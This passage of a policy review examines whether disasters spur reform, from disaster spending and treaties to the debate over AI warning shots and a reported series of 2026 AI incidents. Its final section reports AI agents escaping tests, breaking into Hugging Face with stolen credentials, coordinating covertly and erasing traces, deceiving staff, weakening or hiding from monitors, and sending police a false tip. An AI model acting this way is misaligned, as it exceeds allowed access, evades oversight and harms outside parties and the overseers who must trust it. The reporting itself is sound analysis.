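| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | 1 cent |

These figures cover the three years before each election, in 2008 prices. They leave out grants to fire departments, most of which were to prepare for terrorism. Including those grants raises preparedness spending in the last period to $3.55 per person, or 5 cents per dollar of relief. The government had learned from earlier crises, but mostly how to send money faster. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the shift towards relief came partly from criticism after the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco and Hurricane Andrew, which had concentrated on how slowly victims got help.

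Healy and Malhotra estimated how damage in a county varied with earlier spending on preparedness there. Allowing for past damage and relief, 1 percent more spending over the previous two election cycles went with about 0.11 percent less damage. The country suffered $16.5 billion of damage a year and spent $195 million a year on preparedness, so an extra 1 percent would cost about $2 million a year and prevent about $17 million of damage. In their own, more careful calculation, each dollar brought a benefit of more than $7 within one election cycle and about $15 in total. A 2005 study by the Multihazard Mitigation Council, cited by Birkland, found a return of $4 per dollar. These are averages, and the return on extra spending would fall as governments used up the best projects, but even a return of $4 could fall a long way before extra spending cost more than it saved.

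The evidence about voters is less secure. Earlier research suggested that politics influenced nearly half of FEMA's relief payments, so presidents may have sent money to places where they already expected to gain votes. Voters can also hardly reward preparedness spending of about a dollar per person over three years, because they are unlikely to notice it. Relief cheques arrive soon after a storm, but a levee may not be useful until years after the president who paid for it has left office.

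The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, which found that voters want preparedness more than legislators assume. The older study found that voters did not reward preparedness, but both findings could be right, since people can favour something in a survey without thinking about it when they vote. A politician who publicised preparedness might therefore win votes for it.

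### How long people remember a flood

The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino surveyed Americans and found that people who had been heavily exposed to disasters were no more willing to support spending on preparedness than people who had not.

People do react when they are protecting their own homes, but only temporarily. The economist Justin Gallagher (2014) studied flood insurance in communities across the United States from 1990 to 2007. In the year after a large flood, the number of policies in the flooded communities rose by about 9 percent. It then fell steadily and returned to its old level within about a decade. The number of policies rose by about a third as much in communities that had not flooded but received the same television stations.

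A 9 percent rise is small. In a town where 100 of 1,000 households had insurance, nine more would buy it after a flood. Gallagher found that the pattern fitted a model in which people update their beliefs sensibly but forget old floods, or never hear about those from before they moved in.

The engineer who could not tell whether the yearly chance of a disaster was 1 percent or 0.1 percent should need about 250 quiet years to cancel the effect of one disaster on the estimate. A homeowner who reasoned the same way about floods might be right to buy insurance after one, but would have no good reason to drop it ten years later. Reforms that depend on public fear therefore have perhaps a few years to become law, and should not need much public attention after that.

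### Whether economic crises bring reform

Economists have made the most direct tests of the claim that crises bring reform. Comparing countries before and after a crisis would be misleading, because a country with 2,000 percent inflation will probably have less a few years later whatever its government does. In *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2001), Allan Drazen and William Easterly therefore tested whether countries in extreme trouble later did better than countries in moderate trouble. Extreme cases that merely drift back towards normal should still end up somewhat worse than moderate ones, but they could end up better if a severe crisis forces governments to reform.

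Countries with extremely high inflation later had lower inflation than countries where it had been only fairly high. The same was true of the black market premium, the gap between the official price of foreign currency and its street price. But Drazen and Easterly found no such pattern for shrinking economies, large budget deficits, or large deficits in trade and other payments with foreign countries.

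One reason may be that extreme inflation hurts almost everybody and a determined government can stop it within months, while slow growth has many causes and is something a government can't end by decree. The test also measured results instead of laws, so it couldn't distinguish a government whose reforms failed during a recession from one that did nothing. The failure to find an effect on growth is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than it first appears.

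Abdul Abiad and Ashoka Mody (2005) measured policy more directly, scoring how far 35 countries had freed their financial systems from government control between 1973 and 1996. Governments were more likely to liberalise after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency. After a banking crisis, they were more likely to reverse earlier liberalisation. But this measure treats liberalisation as reform, so some of the stricter banking rules that governments adopted after 2008 would count as reversals.

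Nauro Campos, Cheng Hsiao and Jeffrey Nugent (2010) found that political crises predicted reform better than economic crises did, which fits Kingdon's view that a problem alone is not enough to bring about change. Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that after financial crises voters tended to become more polarised and governing coalitions weaker. A financial crisis can therefore make reform both more urgent and harder to pass.

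These studies support the claim that some crises make some reforms more likely. The evidence is strongest for very high inflation and currency crises, and weak for ordinary recessions. Nothing in it suggests that a crisis is necessary for reform.

### Early warnings and false alarms

All of these studies begin with a crisis, whereas *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2001 report by the EU's European Environment Agency, begins with warnings. It traces the history of fourteen hazards, including asbestos, X-rays and overfishing. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm that asbestos dust was doing to workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

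The report shows that governments can ignore good evidence for a century, but it covered only hazards that turned out to be real. Critics of precaution had long argued that false alarms were common and expensive, so Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms for the agency's second volume in 2013.

The cases came from books and articles claiming that regulators had overreacted. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted to prevent a harm that later evidence showed did not exist. Only four qualified: American vaccination against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and measures against a feared return of a maize disease in 1971. Many of the other hazards had turned out to be real. In some cases scientists were still unsure, and in others no government had acted.

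Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms in a list of 88 complaints, so the rate of less than 5 percent doesn't measure how often warnings in general are false. Their definition leaves out wrong warnings that governments ignored, however many there were. It is also hard to meet, because showing that something is harmless can take decades. The study shows that most of the critics' own examples were bad ones, but it gives little guidance on how far to trust the next warning.

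A false alarm can do harm. In 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it, or about 450 cases, of which around 30 were fatal. In their 1978 study, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for treating the production and use of the vaccine as a single decision. If the government had stored the doses until the virus reappeared, it would still have spent much of the money, but the vaccine would not have injured anyone.

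False alarms can also make people ignore the next warning. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. Forecasters should keep issuing warnings, since they can't catch real tornadoes without some false alarms, but each needless warning does harm beyond the money it wastes.

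### Which shocks produce treaties

A blog post compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19 to find out when a shock leads to an international agreement. It concluded that five conditions help: an institution that can host the talks, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a solution that is ready to use. By this account, Chernobyl and the ozone hole met the conditions, while Three Mile Island and Covid-19 each lacked some of them.

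The conditions are sensible, but four main cases are not enough to establish them. If a researcher considers twenty features of these events that are unrelated to treaties, each as likely to be present as absent, any one of them has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the results in all four cases. The chance that at least one of the twenty does is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or about 72 percent. The cases were also famous ones, picked partly because writers on AI governance often mention them, though they were deliberately chosen to include shocks with different results.

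The ozone case fits less well than it seems. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the most successful treaty of the group, the cause of the ozone hole was still unproven and the solution was only partly ready. Judging fairly whether interests align is even harder, because the best evidence that governments were ready to agree is usually the agreement itself.

Three other shocks provide a further test of the remaining four conditions.

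| | Titanic, 1912 | Pan Am Flight 103, 1988 | Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution to host talks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to several countries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ready solution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Treaty in 1914 | Treaty in 1991 | Warning system, no treaty |

The bombing of Flight 103 fits the list. Governments used the UN's aviation agency to negotiate a treaty that requires manufacturers to add a detectable chemical to plastic explosives. The Titanic does not fit, which suggests that an institution may speed up a treaty without being necessary for one. No international body for shipping existed in 1912, yet governments signed a convention on lifeboats, radio and ice patrols 21 months after the ship sank, though the First World War kept the convention from fully taking effect.

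The tsunami met all four conditions and killed about 230,000 people in more than a dozen countries, but it led to no new treaty. Governments worked through a UNESCO commission to build a warning system for the Indian Ocean, like the one already operating in the Pacific. The system probably helped people on the coast more than another convention would have, so a study that counts only treaties would record one of the more useful responses to a disaster as a failure.

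These three cases are famous too. A proper test would start from a list of all accidents and disasters above a certain size, and have people rate the conditions without knowing which events had led to agreements. Until somebody does that, the five conditions are a reasonable checklist for negotiators but a weak basis for predicting what governments will do after the next shock.

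## The dispute over warning signs of dangerous AI

Researchers can count the treaties that followed past disasters, but the disaster that writers on AI fear has not happened. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and about superintelligence, which would far surpass people and might escape their control. They disagree about whether any event will frighten governments into acting before such a disaster, and whether it makes sense to wait for one.

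### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2017 that no event would ever make it socially safe to be alarmed about AGI. He started from the smoke-filled room experiment, in which people with calm companions mostly failed to report smoke. He thought they feared looking foolish and mistook this fear for doubt that there was a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but nobody is embarrassed to leave when it rings, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

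Yudkowsky expected no clear warning that AGI was close, partly because experts often fail to see an invention coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Fermi, who called a chain reaction a remote possibility in 1939, produced one in 1942. AI researchers who judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels will always think it is far away, because their job is to do whatever is hardest at the time. Whenever a computer does something impressive, people can decide the task was easier than they had thought, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

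He also doubted that the experts' confidence came from any real forecast. At one conference, a panel of leading researchers mostly agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI would certainly not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One example was a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The Winograd prediction held, but a program scored 90 percent in 2019, soon after the two years ended.

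Yudkowsky concluded that people who wait for a clear sign will still be waiting when AGI arrives. He suggested that people who feel too uncertain to act can test themselves by imagining that everybody else shares their estimate of the danger and thinks it normal to act on it. If their hesitation disappears, they were worried about what others would think.

The examples of Wright and Fermi show only that long forecasts can be wrong. Other people said "fifty years" and were right, as Yudkowsky admits, but their forecasts are less often remembered. His case for acting early doesn't depend on these examples, though. If AGI might be five or fifty years away and the precautions take ten, waiting until the date is clear is already risky.

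### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021) agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but denied that fire alarms remove that fear. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with passive actors stayed in the room even when an alarm rang too. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and readily obeyed a person in a vest who told them to leave. These films are weak evidence, but they are enough to show that an alarm does not reliably get a group to leave.

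Grace thinks that alarms mostly work in other ways. They wake sleeping people and give cautious people something to cite besides their own fear. In schools and dormitories, people also leave because someone in authority made a rule that they must. Whoever wrote the rule was not near a fire at the time, and so could be careful without looking scared. NASA's rule about asteroids with a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth worked the same way. People build alarms of this kind, and they could build one for AI.

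She also argued that people seldom need an alarm to take a danger seriously. Concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA began with a few worried scientists and spread as they gathered evidence and argued with colleagues. Many people also worried about climate change and Covid-19, though there was never a moment when everyone agreed. She thought embarrassment slows this process but does not stop it. She therefore advised people to keep watching the evidence and correct for their own reluctance to look frightened, but not to rush to act merely because no alarm will come.

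Events since 2017 support Grace on how concern spreads. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Worry about AI had become respectable without a disaster, though the release of ChatGPT six months earlier had surprised many people. But Yudkowsky could reply that the same companies kept building more powerful systems. Grace admitted that the normal process did not look "obviously up to the challenge". The biologists who paused their work in 1974 only had to persuade a few laboratories, and they risked much less money than the AI companies would.

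### Whether a warning shot would help

Other writers hope for, or at least expect, a survivable AI disaster that serves as a warning. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that rapid international progress may be possible only after a crisis. The United States does not want to restrain its own industry, and China cannot accept inspectors who would see how its models work. Regulators everywhere are short of money and expertise. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which according to the paper is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

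Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis and warn that crises often produce bad rules. They want governments to prepare by drafting treaties now, including "red lines" that no AI system may cross. They also recommend giving national AI security institutes formal powers to act in an emergency, and setting up private channels between rival governments, like the hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis.

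The advice is better supported than the claim that a crisis may be necessary. The negotiators of the Chernobyl conventions finished within five months partly because they had earlier guidelines to work from. But Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises to study in detail: the financial crash, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and Covid-19. A study that starts from crises can't show what governments would have done without one. The first bans on CFC spray cans and the search for asteroids came without a crisis, though neither required rival powers to give up something they both badly wanted.

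A more pessimistic view is that the warning shot may never come, or that people will misread it. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a germ, for example, AI companies could say that the real danger was terrorists and that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

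The supplement's main precedent is Covid-19. Some scientists thought the virus might have escaped from a laboratory, but governments did not ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. This precedent is less clear because in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding some of these experiments for three years. Those accidents killed nobody, but investigators could say exactly what had gone wrong, which they still can't do for Covid-19.

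### Eight criteria and a pandemic

In 2026, supporters of a halt to the most advanced AI development published eight criteria that a warning shot would have to meet. They applied the first seven to several possible disasters, including a pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI.

| Criterion | A pandemic started with the help of AI |
|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Plausible, though safeguards may prevent it |
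| Early enough | Doubtful, since governments would be busy with the disease while AI companies carried on |
| Visceral | Yes |
| Sudden | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes |
| People blame AI | Doubtful, since a germ designed with AI may look natural |
| People turn against AI development | Doubtful, since doctors would be using AI to fight the disease |
| A response is ready | Not assessed, because it depends little on the type of disaster |

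The argument about blame is the most convincing, because investigators would have to establish both where the germ came from and what software its maker had used. An AI company might have records of the conversations, but a careful criminal would use a model that nobody monitors.

A long list of requirements can make almost any event look unlikely to prompt action. If a disaster had an 80 percent chance of meeting each of eight criteria, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 17 percent chance of meeting them all. But the criteria are not independent, since a sudden and visceral event will usually also be unexpected. An event can also help without meeting every criterion. The ozone hole opened gradually and had no proven cause in 1987, yet it probably strengthened the Montreal Protocol.

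### Hoping for a disaster, and acting without one

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to hoping for a warning shot. They find it callous and think it gives people an excuse to put off the dull work of persuasion. If an AI system that runs hospital equipment killed several thousand patients in intensive care, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have stopped following the story. Only those who already understood the danger would see the deaths as a warning, so campaigners have to explain the danger to the public beforehand.

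Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that people should prepare, but they disagree about how. If change comes in short bursts, as in Kingdon's policy windows, campaigners should have proposals ready and avoid wasting their credibility on demands that nobody will accept yet. If opinion shifts gradually, they should ask for what they want now. Campaigners can do some of both, but an organisation with ten employees has to decide how many will draft laws and how many will talk to voters.

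A more hopeful argument is that political leaders will act before a disaster once they see that AI could kill them too. Floods and oil spills seldom threaten the people who decide whether to prevent them, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control might kill everyone. Leaders might then treat it like a possible war. They took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one, but the American government responded to Szilárd's warning by building the bomb, because it was even more afraid that Germany would build one first. Leaders who fear that AI could kill them may likewise act early but make the danger worse.

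### A race that a larger disaster may not slow

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he revised in May 2026, uses a mathematical model to explain how this could happen. Two countries are racing to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I and has a probability π of getting a safe system worth V. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. In the simplest version the loser gets no share of the prize, so the payoffs are:

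Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 80 percent. The leader can expect to lose 130 and the follower 200. Both would lose nothing if nobody deployed AGI. But each would rather lead than follow, by a margin of 70, so they race. If D, the loss from a catastrophe, doubles to 2,000, the leader expects to lose 330 and the follower 400. The margin is still 70 because (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels when a country compares them.

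A country prefers leading to following when V exceeds I/π, which is 12.5 here. Deploying AGI is worth the risks to that country only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because countries in it deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 512.5 without changing the lower one, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

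The result depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy AGI anyway. If there is instead a probability q that the rival will also hold back, waiting has an expected loss of 200 × (1 − q), and it is better than leading once q is above 35 percent. If D doubles, q needs to be above only 17.5 percent. A worse catastrophe therefore encourages restraint, as long as each country thinks the other might reciprocate. Tan's race differs from the ten-country example, where every contribution reduced the danger, because one country's restraint alone does not reduce it.

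Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, cooperation can be the best choice for both sides if the expected harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, while in his the rival is already accelerating. Which model fits better depends on whether governments can check what their rivals are doing and make believable promises, as nuclear disarmament also did.

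Tan concludes from his model that a warning shot would not slow the race unless it also led governments to change the payoffs. This is too strong, because he treats a warning shot mainly as news about how bad a catastrophe would be. An accident can also show that AGI is less likely to be safe. If the probability that it is safe, π, fell from 80 to 50 percent, the advantage of leading would drop from 70 to 40. That would not stop the race in this example, but it might if the prize were smaller or the cost higher.

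A warning shot could also speed up the race if the accident made each side distrust the other's engineers more than its own. If a country thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 170, and it rises further as D grows.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. In the first, a developer would deposit money that it would lose if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to be twice D to remove the suicide region completely, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that much. In the second, the winner would promise the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be about 49 percent in the example above.

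### What AI researchers believe

The charge that AI experts are complacent is only partly right. In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5 percent. Most of those invited did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Still, 5 percent is a high risk for such an outcome, and engineers would close a bridge that had the same chance of collapsing.

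Anonymous surveys can reveal pluralistic ignorance, and they find a good deal of worry about AI. But many prominent researchers have expressed the same worry under their own names, so embarrassment may matter less now than it did in 2017.

The forecasts of when AI will match people deserve less trust. The 2016 survey asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully take over every occupation. The typical answers were about 45 and 120 years away, a gap of about 75 years. In 2023 they were 2047 and 2116, still a gap of 69 years. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap, since researchers asked about all occupations had to give dates for several particular jobs beforehand. But if researchers had a settled view of the future, the wording should not change their answers so much.

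*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts about the arguments for existential risk from AI. One group saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Of all respondents, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The experts who were least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas.

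The survey suggests that many unworried experts did not reach their view by examining the main arguments and rejecting them, though some may be right by luck. It doesn't show that ignorance made them calm, since people who think a danger is far-fetched have little reason to read about it. At least 57 percent of the respondents had not heard of instrumental convergence but still thought researchers should be concerned, so most of the concerned experts must have had other reasons.

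### How good the forecasts were

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes a good high-school essay (2016 survey) | 2026 | Chatbots could do it by about 2023 |
| AI reads medical scans better than radiologists (Geoffrey Hinton, 2016) | Within 5 years, perhaps 10 | Demand for radiologists was still high in 2025 |
| Best score on a set of competition mathematics problems in June 2022 (paid forecasters, 2021) | 13 percent | 50 percent |
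| Best accuracy of image software against deliberate tricks in June 2022 (same forecasters) | 70 percent | 67 percent |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (2022 tournament) | 2030 (AI and other risk experts), 2035 (forecasters with good records) | July 2025 |
| AI writes 90 percent of code (Dario Amodei, March 2025) | Within 3 to 6 months | Not across the industry |

These are well-known examples, not a random sample. In most of them, AI passed a test sooner than forecasters expected or was slower than they expected to change a profession. The experts therefore seem complacent or gullible depending on whether people cite only the mathematics results or only the radiologists.

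The mathematical olympiad forecast came from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. When its researchers checked the short-term predictions in 2025, they found that participants who worried more about AI had not been clearly more accurate than those who worried less, so the results so far do not show which group is right about the danger itself.

### When unconcern is well founded

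*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for staying calm. They argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to be at least as slow with AI, especially where mistakes can kill people. That would give society time to notice problems and fix them.

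They also think that people can control a powerful system by limiting its access and monitoring what it does, even if its goals are imperfect. They reject numerical estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy. Astronomers can calculate how often asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a record of AI takeovers or a tested theory for calculating the odds of one.

This is a serious argument, and the slow progress in radiology supports it. It is weaker against dangers that do not depend on hospitals or banks adopting AI, because an AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory on the day it is ready. The incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, also show that existing controls can fail. The lack of a reliable estimate does not justify assuming either that the risk is tiny or that it is 5 percent.

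Several signs suggest that an expert's calm is well founded. The expert can state the argument for worrying in a form that worried people accept, supports precautions whose burden is small compared with the possible harm, and says in advance what would change their mind. Narayanan and Kapoor do fairly well by these standards. They favour reporting of AI incidents and more openness from AI companies. In late 2025 they published a joint article with forecasters who expect AGI much sooner, agreeing that an AGI far stronger than present systems would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor do better than the panellists who were sure that AGI was far away but struggled to name anything AI would still be unable to do in two years.

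Dated predictions would help most, but only where the two sides expect different things. For example, worried experts might give an event an 80 percent chance of happening by 2028, while calm experts give it 20 percent. If it doesn't happen, someone who began undecided should think the calm experts are four times as likely to be right. After three independent events with these odds fail to happen, that rises to 64 times. If both sides give the event a 50 percent chance, the result won't help anyone decide which side to believe. The same standards apply to worried experts, who should also be able to name something that would reassure them.

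## What followed the AI incidents of 2026

Writers on AI had argued for years about whether a small disaster would make governments prepare for a large one. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI systems broke into another company's computers without being told to, and other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents. By early December, OpenAI had twice paused some of its training and Americans had elected a new Congress, but the United States still had no federal law on the safety of the most advanced models.

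### The incidents and the harm they did

OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack, and had deliberately left some safeguards off. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using the internet. They escaped from the test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The law professor Klonick (2026) writes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that OpenAI said the agents had been trying to cheat on the test.

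Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that its own agents were probably responsible. It later reported that it had realised this only on 20 July, and that the attack had lasted from 11 to 13 July. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) summarises two investigations published in August, which found that hundreds of agents had worked together, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and tried to erase the traces. Carson runs an advocacy group that wants AI regulated, but one of the two reports came from OpenAI itself.

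More disclosures followed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) collected most of them in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* and their later monthly reviews.

| Disclosed | Company | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Hacked three companies during tests that were connected to the internet by mistake |
| September | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Entered or probed more outside systems, including American and Australian government websites in OpenAI's case |
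| 9 October | Anthropic | Tried to apply for visas, sent police a false tip about a homicide, and avoided a fee for public data |
| 20 October | OpenAI | Tried to deceive staff and weaken monitoring during internal coding work |

Meta also reported an escape during internal testing. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, such as trying to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

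The known harm was small. Companies lost credentials and had to investigate and repair their systems, and the police in Philadelphia received a false lead. No reported incident had killed or injured anyone. But by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Other incidents may remain undisclosed. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the July case showed the need for better rules on sharing information about incidents.

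The July break-in is the closest event so far to the warning shot that writers on AI had discussed. Supporters of a halt had proposed eight criteria for such an event. The break-in came early and was clearly AI's fault, as the criteria required, but stolen credentials are not a very visceral harm.

### What the companies did

On 28 July, leading safety experts, including staff of AI companies, published a letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It had never paused any development for safety reasons until then, according to Fortune (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate such pauses.

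The break-in was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had set the threshold for such a danger in advance, much as NASA had for asteroids. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, about two weeks after the announcement.

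A week later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. He cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason and promised to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise that day. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but promised nothing similar.

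A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so an agreement would make restraint much easier. But competition law discourages rivals from making agreements. Within a week, four paying AI chatbot users had filed a lawsuit claiming that the companies had illegally coordinated a slowdown. The physicists who tried to keep fission secret in 1939 only had to persuade one another, whereas AI companies may also need the government's permission to cooperate.

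OpenAI paused again in September after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It announced on 25 September that it had stopped training its most capable models, and on 28 September that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total.

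OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped from their test environments and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut off internet access before it resumed training, so the pause achieved something, but the company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. In October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported that they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed this too, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fix.

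Commercial pressure also seems to have remained strong. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing in order to keep releases on schedule. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of whom blamed their dismissal on "prioritizing safety". This is the employee's account, and employers often have other reasons for firing people.

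Anthropic, meanwhile, was preparing to go public. An opinion piece in Common Dreams repeats a report that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80 percent of it. If so, Anthropic would owe roughly $41 billion a year even if it stopped training models. Amodei may sincerely want to slow down, but a long pause by his company alone could ruin it.

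### What was already under way

Several recent AI laws predate the July break-in. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models in 2025, though New York's takes effect only in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed a law on AI audits on 6 July 2026, days before the attack. A further EU law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. European governments had negotiated that delay before the break-in and went ahead with it.

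*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the American government had also become more active before July. In June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit new models for voluntary review. His administration also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from public use, then lifted the controls at the end of the month.

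| | Before OpenAI's admission on 21 July | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Federal checks on models | Voluntary review | Voluntary accord and voluntary safety practices |
| Power to stop a model | Export controls, used in June | Kill switch bill, still in committee |
| Audits and incident reports | Draft bill in the House; Illinois law | More bills in Congress; California laws on evaluators and auditors |
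| Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry begun | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |

Some of what followed had earlier origins. California's legislators had introduced the two bills on evaluators and auditors well before the break-in. On the day of OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing new models, so he had presumably been working on it for some time. The break-in had a clearer role in the company pauses, the kill switch bill and the Senate hearing, all of which referred to it directly.

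The White House had also opposed binding rules before July. In February it told Utah's senators that an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, was "unfixable", and the bill died. The bill does not seem to have hurt him with voters, since he beat a sitting senator in the June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

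### Washington's response

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm", and companies would have to report incidents and preserve the evidence (Stan, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026).

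The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue and sets penalties of up to $20 million a day. The smallest of these companies could lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days. The draft bill that House members had released in June set penalties of up to $1 million a day, so the same loss would take 500 days.

A kill switch would have done little to stop the July attack, which ended a week before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. The rules on reporting and evidence would probably have been more useful. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill exempts testing, where the break-in began. The bill was still in committee in late November, although the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

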